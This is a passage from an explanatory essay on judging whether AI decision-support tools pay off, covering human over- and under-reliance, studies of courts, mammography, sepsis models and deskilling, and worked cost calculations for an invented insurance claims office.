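Someone can follow a tool the right number of times but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues compare four results to separate this problem from over-reliance and under-reliance. In this invented example, the reviewer and the tool disagree about 100 claims. The tool is right on 80% of the 60 claims with typed documents and 30% of the 40 with handwritten ones. The reviewer follows the tool on 75% of each kind.

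| Way of settling the disagreements | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the tool, which is better than never following it | 60 |
| Benchmark: follow the tool on typed claims only | 76 |
| Best use of the tool if the reviewer must follow it 75 times | 70 |
| What the reviewer actually achieves | 55 |

The benchmark is the most anyone could expect from choosing between the two recommendations with the information available. It exceeds the baseline by 16 decisions, which is the most that choosing case by case could add.

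The reviewer follows the tool 75 times when 60 would be best. Even with perfect judgement about when to follow it those extra 15 times, the reviewer would make 70 right decisions instead of 76. Guo and colleagues call this difference of 6 the reliance loss. The reviewer actually makes 55 right decisions, and the further drop of 15 is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell the tool's good advice from its bad. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 16 decisions that could be gained, giving 0.375 and about 0.94. Their sum is above 1, so the reviewer does worse than the baseline.

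Telling this reviewer to trust the tool less could reduce the number of correct decisions. If the reviewer followed the tool on 60% of both kinds of claim, the level of reliance would be exactly right, but only 52 decisions would be correct. Showing the reviewer that the tool is unreliable on handwritten documents could add as many as 21 correct decisions.

The method requires people to record their own judgement before they see the advice. When Guo and colleagues applied it to an experiment with law-school admission questions, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but the reliance loss was very small and the discrimination loss was large. Explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong may therefore be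 more useful than general warnings.

A reanalysis of a hotel-review experiment found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' judgements. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to finding teams that outperform the AI alone. Telling participants how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its answer, while the reliance loss was similar.

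Training may not be enough to prevent these losses. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult a language model on six written cases. Doctors whose model gave advice containing deliberate errors on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the other doctors. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much the training helped.

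### What the tool could add to a person's judgement

A person can make poor use of a tool that has a lot to offer, or good use of one that has almost nothing to offer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, define the most that a tool could add as

extra information value = best expected payoff using the person's decisions and the tool's output − best expected payoff using the person's decisions alone.

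Both payoffs are calculated for a rational decision-maker who knows how often each result occurs with each combination of the person's decision and the tool's output. The person's decisions stand in for whatever information the person already uses.

Their example is whether to carry an umbrella, where getting wet costs 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 50. With invented probabilities, suppose that someone takes an umbrella on half of all days, and that it rains on 60% of those days and 20% of the others. The expected cost is 0.4 × 50 = 20 on umbrella days and 0.2 × 100 = 20 on the others, so the average over all days is 20.

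Suppose a forecast divides the days without an umbrella into two equal groups, with a 40% chance of rain in one and none in the other. On the riskier days, the average loss is 30 with an umbrella and 40 without one. Taking an umbrella on those days, which make up a quarter of all days, reduces the average loss by 10, so the forecast's extra information value is 2.5 per day.

Guo and colleagues also calculate the value for particular outputs, which shows where people could make better use of a tool. They tested the method on chest X-rays, deepfake videos and predictions of reoffending. Some models with similar accuracy differed in how much they could improve people's decisions, and in some comparisons one model was better whatever the payoffs.

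### The average over many experiments

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Because the experiments used different scales, the analysis reports Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

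People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Results varied widely around the average. The combination of person and AI outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), but not on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

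Most of these AI systems were not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the 2024 analysis's overall pattern again in an almost entirely new set of experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.18).

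Only 9% of the results in the update can therefore show whether an organisation would do better to let the AI decide alone, and the experiments that included this comparison may differ from the others. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one office. Finally, g can't go into the equation because it doesn't separate false positives from misses.

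AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a different AI model check a larger sample, but they call for bigger independent audits. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because experiments that used explanations or divided the work could differ from the rest in other ways.

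People may gain little from a model that performs well on its own, as a trial with doctors illustrates. Sánchez reports that 50 doctors working through written cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the doctors' improvement ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one could as easily widen as close the gap between its own score and that of doctors using it.

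The claims office's figures are optimistic by comparison. Its tool's errors cost less per claim than the reviewer's, and in such cases the combination usually does worse than the AI alone, yet here the reviewer with the tool outperforms both. If the reviewer with the tool instead caught 77% of frauds and still wrongly held 8% of honest claims, errors would cost $30.60 per claim, between the tool's $29.50 and the reviewer's $34.75. The tool's net value would fall from $13.65 to $5.65 per claim, less than the $8.00 of fixed costs, and the office would lose $23,500 a year.

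### Trials in courts and clinics

Real courts and clinics give better evidence about deployment than short experiments, because people there know the work and their decisions have consequences. In the Dane County bail trial, a formula's advice did not significantly change judges' error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that bail decisions differed from the formula's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, and overrides were not reliably right.

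The formula tended to be harsher than the judge, so relying on it more would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For predicting new crimes, the data favour the judge alone over the formula alone if demanding bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. At the lower ratios tested, neither was clearly better. Showing the recommendation only in certain high-risk cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point. These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

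A Swedish mammography trial gives much stronger support for a tool. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

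| Result | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues analysed the same trial and reported the count of readings, which fell by 44%, or about 0.9 per woman. Sensitivity rose, false positives stayed the same and radiologists did less work, so the verdict doesn't depend on how the two kinds of error are weighted. If the extra detections do no harm on average, the tool is worth using whenever it costs less per woman than 0.9 of a reading.

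It is harder to establish whether those detections are harmless. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. But the number found between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found later or not at all. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused trouble harms the patient. The trial didn't measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis, and it tested one AI system in one national programme.

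The trial also changed who did what, rather than only giving radiologists advice. The saving came from having only one radiologist read most mammograms, much as the claims office saves time by sending only doubtful claims to its reviewer.

PRISM, a tool for family doctors in Wales, shows that a good prediction can fail to produce a benefit. It estimated each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, so that doctors could offer extra care to those at high risk. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of PRISM in 32 practices with 230,099 patients. All the practices began without the tool, and groups of them received it in a random order, so the researchers could compare periods with and without it while allowing for trends over time.

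Emergency admissions rose by 1% instead of falling. Emergency department visits and time in hospital each rose by 3%, and health service costs rose by £76 per patient per year. Patients who answered a survey reported somewhat better physical health but were slightly less satisfied with their care.

The software probably did not cause all of this. Staff logged in an average of only 8.1 times per practice, mostly to print lists of patients for a payment scheme that Wales had introduced at about the same time. Costs rose by £61 even among the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom the tool was not meant to target. Among the two groups at highest risk, emergency admissions rose in the main analysis, which used a logarithmic scale, but fell slightly in the ordinary count. The trial provides good evidence that introducing PRISM this way did not save money, but weaker evidence that the predictions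 themselves did harm.

A simple calculation before the trial could have warned of the difficulty. Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues (2021), in *Is risk stratification likely to improve the use of NHS resources?*, argue that extra care saves money only if

cost of care per flagged patient < cost of an admission × share of flags that are right / number needed to treat.

Here the number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive the care to prevent one admission, counting only those who would otherwise go to hospital. In the paper's hypothetical practice of 5,000 patients, a tool flags 100, of whom 36 would have an emergency admission costing £2,000. If the care prevents one such admission in 18, it prevents two and saves £4,000, so the practice loses money if it spends more than £40 on each flagged patient. A true positive is worth £2,000 / 18, or about £111, because most of the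 admissions happen despite the care. An office that valued each true positive at £2,000 would overstate the tool's benefit by a factor of 18.

### How far to trust experiments on reliance

Many experiments conclude that people use advice badly, but participants can't reasonably be blamed for missing the best decision if they weren't given the information needed to identify it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one version of the experiment.

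Participants need to know the possible actions and outcomes, the payoff for each combination, and enough about how the advice relates to the outcomes to form an accurate probability. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to book a flight that may be late:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Book** | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| **Do not book** | −0.50 | 0.80 |

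Booking a delayed flight is 1.80 worse than not booking it, and refusing a punctual one is 1.00 worse than booking it. Refusing is therefore the better choice when the chance of delay is above 1 / 2.8, or about 36%. Under these payoffs, booking a flight with a 40% chance of delay is a mistake. If the experimenter never explained the payoffs, the same choice might be sensible for someone who considers both errors equally bad.

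Even with complete instructions, people can lose value by starting with the wrong base rate, misreading the advice, giving it the wrong weight, or choosing the wrong action for the probability they have reached. Researchers can't tell which of these errors occurred if their experiment leaves out the base rate or the payoffs.

This criticism weakens claims about why people over-rely on AI more than it weakens measurements of their performance. A finding that a group with advice made more errors than the AI alone holds whatever the cause. But participants who know the AI's accuracy and how serious each error is might perform better, so the average result from poorly specified experiments could be too pessimistic for an office that explains both to its staff. The criticism applies much less to the bail, mammography and PRISM trials, because they measured decisions or results in working services.

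### A reviewer who ignores the advice

Under-reliance can make a tool worthless even when its advice is good. Suppose the claims office's reviewer spends a minute reading the advice on each claim, ignores it, and then takes the usual ten minutes to decide. Sensitivity stays at 70% and the false positive rate at 5%, so errors still cost $34.75 per claim. The total cost is

$34.75 + 11 × $1 + $0.50 = $46.25.

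That is $1.50 more than without the tool. The expected gain of $13.65 per claim has become a loss of $15,000 a year, or $95,000 including fixed costs. Testing the tool on old claims would not reveal the problem, because the tool itself works as promised.

Partial use can also be too little to cover a tool's fixed costs. Meyer cites a review of clinical decision support in which staff used the tool, on average, only 34.2% of the times they could have. If the office's reviewer used the advice on 34.2% of claims, chosen without regard to how useful the advice was, and the other claims cost nothing extra, the average gain would be $4.67 per claim, which is less than the $8.00 of fixed costs. The reviewer would have to use the advice on at least 59% of claims for the office to break even.

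Requiring staff to follow the tool's advice is not a safe remedy, because the office would pay for reviewers but get the same decisions as from the tool alone. The office gains from a reviewer only if the reviewer overrides the tool on claims the tool gets wrong.

### Loss of skill

The joint error rate may change after people have used a tool for some time. They may lose skills they stop practising, which matters when the tool is unavailable or abstains, and when they need to notice its mistakes.

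Sánchez's search found only one study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool for detecting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

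Inexperience doesn't explain the result. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. According to HMP Global Learning Network, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that included patients' age and sex.

Changes other than a loss of skill might explain this result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. Fewer than half of the later procedures were done without AI, and the patients in that group may have differed from the earlier ones. The study did not assign the tool at random, and three months is too short to show whether any loss would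 last. The result is a reason to watch for loss of skill, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

At the claims office, a similar proportional fall would reduce the reviewer's unaided sensitivity from 70% to about 55%. If the tool were unavailable for 500 claims a year, the additional missed frauds would cost about $7,400 of the $56,500 yearly gain. The loss of skill would be much more serious if it also affected the reviewer's work with the tool, because each percentage point of joint sensitivity is worth $10,000 a year. A fall from 85% to about 79% would cancel the whole gain.

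Loss of skill can also make a tool look better than it is. If the reviewer now catches only 55% of frauds without the tool, and the office uses that rate as its baseline, it would estimate the tool's net value at about $28 per claim, more than twice the original $13.65. The higher figure is relevant to deciding whether to switch the tool off, but not to judging whether buying it was a good decision, because part of the tool's apparent benefit only makes up for skill the reviewer lost by using it.

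Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well people perform unaided, though nobody has shown that such checks improve safety. If the office's reviewer decided 500 randomly chosen claims a year without the tool, the office would give up about $6,800 of the tool's benefit. Only about 25 of those claims would be fraudulent, so a year of checks could easily miss a fall in the reviewer's unaided sensitivity from 70% to 55%.

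## Estimating the inputs and deciding whether the evidence is enough

The claims office's figures are invented, but a real office has to estimate its error costs, base rate, error rates, staff time and fixed costs. Mistakes in these estimates range from ones that hardly affect the decision on whether to deploy the tool to ones that reverse it.

### Putting a price on a diagnostic error

One way to price an error is to estimate what it costs the organisation that makes it. Zellinger and Thomson do this for a wrong medical diagnosis, using data on malpractice lawsuits:

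price of an error = average cost of a lawsuit × probability that an error leads to a lawsuit.

They get the probability from Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities:

P(lawsuit given error) = P(error given lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error).

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $500,000 | Average payout of $485,348, rounded up |
| Share of lawsuits that follow a real error | 2/3 | Doctors' review of past claims |
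| Lawsuits per diagnosis | 1 in 100,000 | One claim per doctor every 13.5 years, three diagnoses an hour |
| Errors per diagnosis | 1 in 100 | One adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year |

With these inputs, one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the price of an error is $500,000 / 1,500, or $333. But Zellinger and Thomson describe the price as about $1,000. The difference could change whether a tool is worth buying. Suppose a tool costs $3 per diagnosis and prevents one error in every 200 diagnoses. At $333 per error, it saves $1.67 per diagnosis, which is less than it costs. At $1,000 per error, it saves $5, which is more than it costs.

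The payout and the lawsuit rate also cover different sets of claims. The payout comes from *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) and is the average for claims that led to a payment, which were 56% of the 1,452 claims sampled. The lawsuit rate comes from *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena, Seabury and colleagues, 2011), which found that 7.4% of doctors faced a claim each year but only 1.6% had one that led to a payment. Multiplying the average payment by the rate of all claims overstates payouts more than fourfold. Counting only paid claims lowers the price of an error to about $72. Adding the average cost of defending a claim, $52,521 whether or not the patient wins, raises it to about $107.

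A higher error rate lowers the estimated cost of each error. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong instead of one in 100, the same number of lawsuits would be spread over five times as many errors, so each error would appear to cost a fifth as much.

The most serious problem is that the estimate includes the payer's liability but not the harm to the patient. It values an error at zero unless it leads to a lawsuit, and by these inputs 1,499 of every 1,500 errors do not. Studdert and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the great majority of patients injured by negligence never sue. If the average error does $5,000 of harm to the patient (an invented figure), the $3 tool that looked like a poor purchase at $333 per error prevents $25 of harm per diagnosis.

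If a hospital already includes patients' harm in the total, adding payouts would count harm twice, because payouts compensate patients for that harm. Legal expenses are an additional cost, and in Studdert and colleagues' sample they came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. Jena and colleagues also mention burdens that doctors can't insure against, such as lost time, stress and damage to their reputation.

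Zellinger and Thomson set the price of an error from the point of view of the organisation using the tool, so liability is a reasonable starting point. They also recommend finding the best option over a range of prices when the true price is uncertain. For an error in diagnosis, that range should extend well above $1,000.

A more direct method is to trace what happens after a right and a wrong decision. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a model that predicts which hospital patients are likely to die within a year, so that staff can talk to them about the care they want. Talking to a correctly flagged patient would save about $8,400, while talking to one who didn't need it would cost about $3,300. The hospital breaks even if 3,300 / (8,400 + 3,300), or about 28%, of the flags are right. These figures are only financial, so a hospital would need to estimate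 separately what the conversation is worth to the patient.

### The cost of finding out the costs

Estimating the cost of each kind of error takes work, and the model should include the cost of that work. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) calls this work judgment, the costly process of finding out the payoff of each action in each situation. For example, a bank that is unsure whether a card purchase is fraudulent has to pay someone to estimate the cost of declining a legitimate purchase and the cost of approving a fraudulent one.

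In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one with an unknown payoff. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safe action pays $10, while the risky one is equally likely to pay $20 or lose $10 in any situation. The risky action pays $5 on average, so the decision-maker takes the safe one. A perfect prediction of the situation is worth nothing by itself, because the decision-maker still doesn't know what the risky action would pay. A decision-maker who also uses judgment to work out that payoff can take the risky action when it pays $20 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of $15. Prediction and judgment together are therefore worth $5, minus the cost of the judgment.

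The basic version of the model treats this work as a decision cost because people have to repeat it for every decision. If an organisation can reuse the answer, the work is a fixed cost instead. The claims office would pay $10,000 a year if its reviewer spent an extra minute on each claim judging what was at stake, whereas a single 100-hour study of past frauds would cost $6,000.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do this work. Language models can now do part of it, though people still have to decide whose losses count. In the UtilityBench tests, models ranked the seriousness of errors much as human judges did.

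The office also needs only as much precision as the decision requires. The break-even cost of a missed fraud is about $1,247, so if the office is confident that the average cost is above $1,500, it doesn't need a more precise estimate.

### Auditing the base rate

The reviewer working alone catches 350 of the year's 500 frauds, so the office's records show a base rate of 3.5% instead of 5%. Using the recorded rate, the office would estimate the tool's yearly gain at about $11,000 instead of $56,500.

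A random audit can correct this. Suppose the office thoroughly investigates 500 of the 9,175 claims that the reviewer would pay. It should expect to find about eight frauds, but could easily find as few as three or as many as 14 by chance. Scaled up to all the paid claims, its estimate could therefore range from 55 to 257 missed frauds a year, and its estimate of the base rate from 4.1% to 6.1%.

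This estimate of the fraud rate is precise enough, because the tool pays for itself if more than about 3.1% of claims are fraudulent. But the reviewer's unaided sensitivity, estimated from the same audit, could be from 58% to 86%. If it is 58%, the tool would be well worth buying, but if it is 86%, the tool would catch no more frauds than the reviewer does alone.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

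A bank can count how many of its borrowers defaulted, but it doesn't learn how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. If 100 such loans lost an average of $200 each, the information would cost $20,000.

Medical records have similar gaps. Wong and colleagues, who tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model, counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the model's failure to flag it didn't count as a miss.

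Successful treatment can also hide an outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a tool can appear to get worse because staff act on its warnings. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate if nobody treats them. A tool flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 60.

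| | If nobody acts on the flags | If staff treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 40 of 850 | 40 of 850 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Share of flags that appear right | 40% | 20% |

A hospital that saw only the last column might switch off a tool that was preventing 30 deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

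The hospital could keep measuring the true rates by hiding the tool's output for some randomly chosen patients, but those patients might miss useful treatment. Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding back 30 deteriorations restores the original figures. In simulations, the method closely recovered the true error rates, but it depends on a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for tools that score the same patient repeatedly, like the Epic model.

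### Test data unlike the cases in use

The first version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in use than its vendor's figures suggested. Contagion's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools* reports that Epic gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The independent study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019.

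*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays and that the model missed 1,709 of them. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%. The model sent alerts for 18% of patients. If that means 18% of stays, about 6,900 stays had an alert, and about 12% of those involved sepsis.

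NHLBI also describes the model as 63% effective at detecting sepsis, which confuses the AUC with sensitivity. An AUC of 0.63 means that 63% of the time, the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

Many of the correct alerts probably had little value, because doctors were already treating the patient. According to Contagion, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely treatment. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each of these patients.

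Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on the treatment patients received, while the Michigan researchers used criteria from US health agencies. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor also contributed. Such a model can do well in tests by identifying patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

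Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget describes a review of studies published up to August 2025 that put the average AUC at 0.65.

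Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own data. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions in four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flags that were right, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

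The second version was better everywhere, but hospitals still can't use each other's figures. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases.

Even the 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients. The second version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who had met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%, although doctors may well recognise without the tool that these patients are ill.

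In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. The new study also didn't measure whether the second version reduces deaths, so a hospital can use it to estimate error rates but not the value of a true positive.

A hospital can measure a tool's error rates on its own patients by running it silently, so that it scores real cases but nobody sees the scores. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (2026) recommends doing this before a tool influences care. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't prompt treatment that prevents a predicted outcome and makes a correct prediction look wrong. But a silent trial doesn't test how people use the tool.

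### Decline over time

A tool's error rates can change after a successful test. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists possible causes, including new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in how staff code records, and reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a study in which only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after deployment.

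Suppose fraudsters gradually learn to avoid the claims office's tool, and the share of frauds that the reviewer catches with it falls by two percentage points a year. The yearly gain would be $56,500 in the first year, $36,500 in the second and $16,500 in the third. In the fourth year the office would lose $3,500. Its total gain over the four years would be $106,000, but it would expect $226,000 if it multiplied the first year's gain by four.

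Retraining a tool on recent cases can restore its accuracy but can also introduce new errors. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns that few developers account for the treatment their models prompt. If treatment saves most high-risk patients, a model trained on the resulting records may predict a low risk for such patients.

### Time and fixed costs

Staff time is easy to measure but hard to estimate from memory. In METR's first trial, for example, developers thought they had saved time when they had actually taken longer. An office should therefore time a random sample of cases with and without the tool, including those where the tool didn't help.

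People often underestimate fixed costs because they count the software but not the staff time. Donovan, Abell and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation costs of hospital-based computerised decision support systems*, found that labour was the largest cost of implementing a system. At a children's cancer unit in Guatemala, training for an early warning system took six hours per nurse. At $1 a minute, giving 500 nurses that much training would cost $180,000, none of which would appear in a vendor's quote. Donovan and colleagues also say estimates should include the cost of eventually removing a system.

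Few studies measure such costs. Meyer cites Donovan and colleagues' review for the nine papers out of 1,836, but that ratio exaggerates the scarcity because many of the 1,836 search results were irrelevant. After reading papers in full, the reviewers rejected 99 for not costing implementation and accepted eight, then found a ninth through citations. By that count, still only about one in 12 papers measured the costs. Meyer also cites a review of the economic effects of decision support in hospitals, in which 29 of 3,113 potentially relevant articles dealt with the subject.

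*Economic Value of Data and Analytics for Health Care Providers* (2020) summarises an older review that identified 148 papers on decision support. Of these, 22 analysed costs and 13 implied savings. Organisations may be less likely to publish a study of a tool that lost money, so published savings could overstate the typical result.

*Implementation of clinical decision support in young children with acute gastroenteritis* reports a randomised trial with 222 children. Care cost an average of €346 with the tool and €350 without it, and the tool cost €7,000 to develop and introduce. If the €4 difference were real, the hospital would need to treat 1,750 patients with the tool to recover that cost. But the trial found no reliable difference in costs, so the true break-even volume could be much lower or might not exist.

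### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to find where the verdict changes. (It is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test.) The table gives the value of each input at which the claims office would break even on giving its reviewer the tool, after fixed costs and with the other inputs unchanged.

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
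| Sensitivity of reviewer with tool | 85% | 79% | −7% |
| Sensitivity of reviewer alone | 70% | 76% | +8% |
| Base rate | 5% | 3.1% | −37% |
| Cost of a missed fraud | $2,000 | $1,247 | −38% |
| Claims per year | 10,000 | 5,860 | −41% |
| Reviewer's minutes per claim with tool | 8 | 13.65 | +71% |
| Fixed costs per year | $80,000 | $136,500 | +71% |
| False positive rate of reviewer with tool | 8% | 13.9% | +74% |
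| Cost of holding an honest claim | $100 | $298 | +198% |

The office should spend most of its effort estimating the two sensitivities, because small errors in either would reverse the conclusion. It can be much less careful about the cost of holding an honest claim, unless it includes the customer's losses.

Changing one input at a time can make a tool look safer than it is. If the reviewer using the tool caught 82% of frauds, the office would still gain $26,500 a year. It would gain $26,200 if the base rate were 4%, and $34,000 if a missed fraud cost $1,700. If all three were true at once, the office would lose $12,200 a year.

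The sensitivities are also among the hardest inputs to measure. A pilot with 1,000 claims contains only about 50 frauds. If the reviewer catches 85% of them with the tool, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 75% to 95%. The office loses $43,500 a year at the low end of that interval and gains $156,500 at the high end.

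The same pilot measures the false positive rate well, because it contains about 950 honest claims. An observed rate of 8% has an interval of about 6% to 10%, far below the break-even rate of 13.9%.

The baseline is uncertain too. Suppose the reviewer handles another 1,000 claims without the tool and catches 70% of the frauds. The 15-point difference then has an interval from about −1 to 31 points, so data from the two groups wouldn't establish that the tool helps.

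### When another trial is worth its cost

An inconclusive pilot justifies another trial only if the new result could change the decision. Even then, the trial is worth running only if it prevents more expected loss than it costs.

Suppose the claims office is considering a three-year contract. It knows every input except the reviewer's sensitivity with the tool, which it thinks is equally likely to be 85% or 75%.

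| | Sensitivity is 85% | Sensitivity is 75% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy the tool | $169,500 | −$130,500 | $19,500 |
| Reject the tool | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without a trial, the office should deploy the tool. Deploying has a 50% chance of being a mistake that costs $130,500, so the expected loss from deploying wrongly is $65,250. Even a trial that revealed the true sensitivity with certainty would be worth no more than that.

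A pilot with 50 frauds is less informative. The best rule is to deploy the tool if the reviewer catches at least 40 of them. A tool that gives 85% sensitivity passes this test 88% of the time, and one that gives 75% passes 26% of the time. Running the pilot and following this rule has an expected value of about $57,500, which is $38,000 more than deploying immediately.

The office has to investigate all 1,000 claims thoroughly to find out which are fraudulent. If this costs $25 per claim, the pilot costs $25,000 and is worth running. A trial with 3,000 claims would give a much narrower interval, but it would cost $75,000, which is more than even perfect information would be worth.

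The result of the first pilot determines whether a second is worth running. If the reviewer catches 43 of the 50 frauds, the probability that the true sensitivity is 85% rises from 50% to 86%. The expected loss from deploying wrongly falls to about $18,400, which is less than the $25,000 a second pilot would cost, so the office should deploy the tool even though the 95% interval still includes sensitivities at which it loses money. If the reviewer catches only 40, the probability is 47%, and a second pilot would be worth about $41,000.

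The calculation also works for an office inclined to reject the tool. If the office thought there was only a 30% chance that the sensitivity was 85%, it would reject the tool without a trial. The expected loss from wrongly rejecting it would be 0.3 × $169,500, or $50,850, which is the most a trial could be worth.

The value of a trial also depends on how long the office will use the answer. If the office with even odds needed the tool for only one year, the expected loss from deploying wrongly would be $21,750. The pilot would then cost more than it could save, and the office should deploy the tool without one.

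## When the average is the wrong guide

An office could have good reasons to reject a tool with a positive expected value, even if it knew every input exactly. The average doesn't show how bad the worst year could be, whether errors come all at once, or who suffers from them. It also leaves out any right customers may have to a human decision.

### A loss the office could not survive

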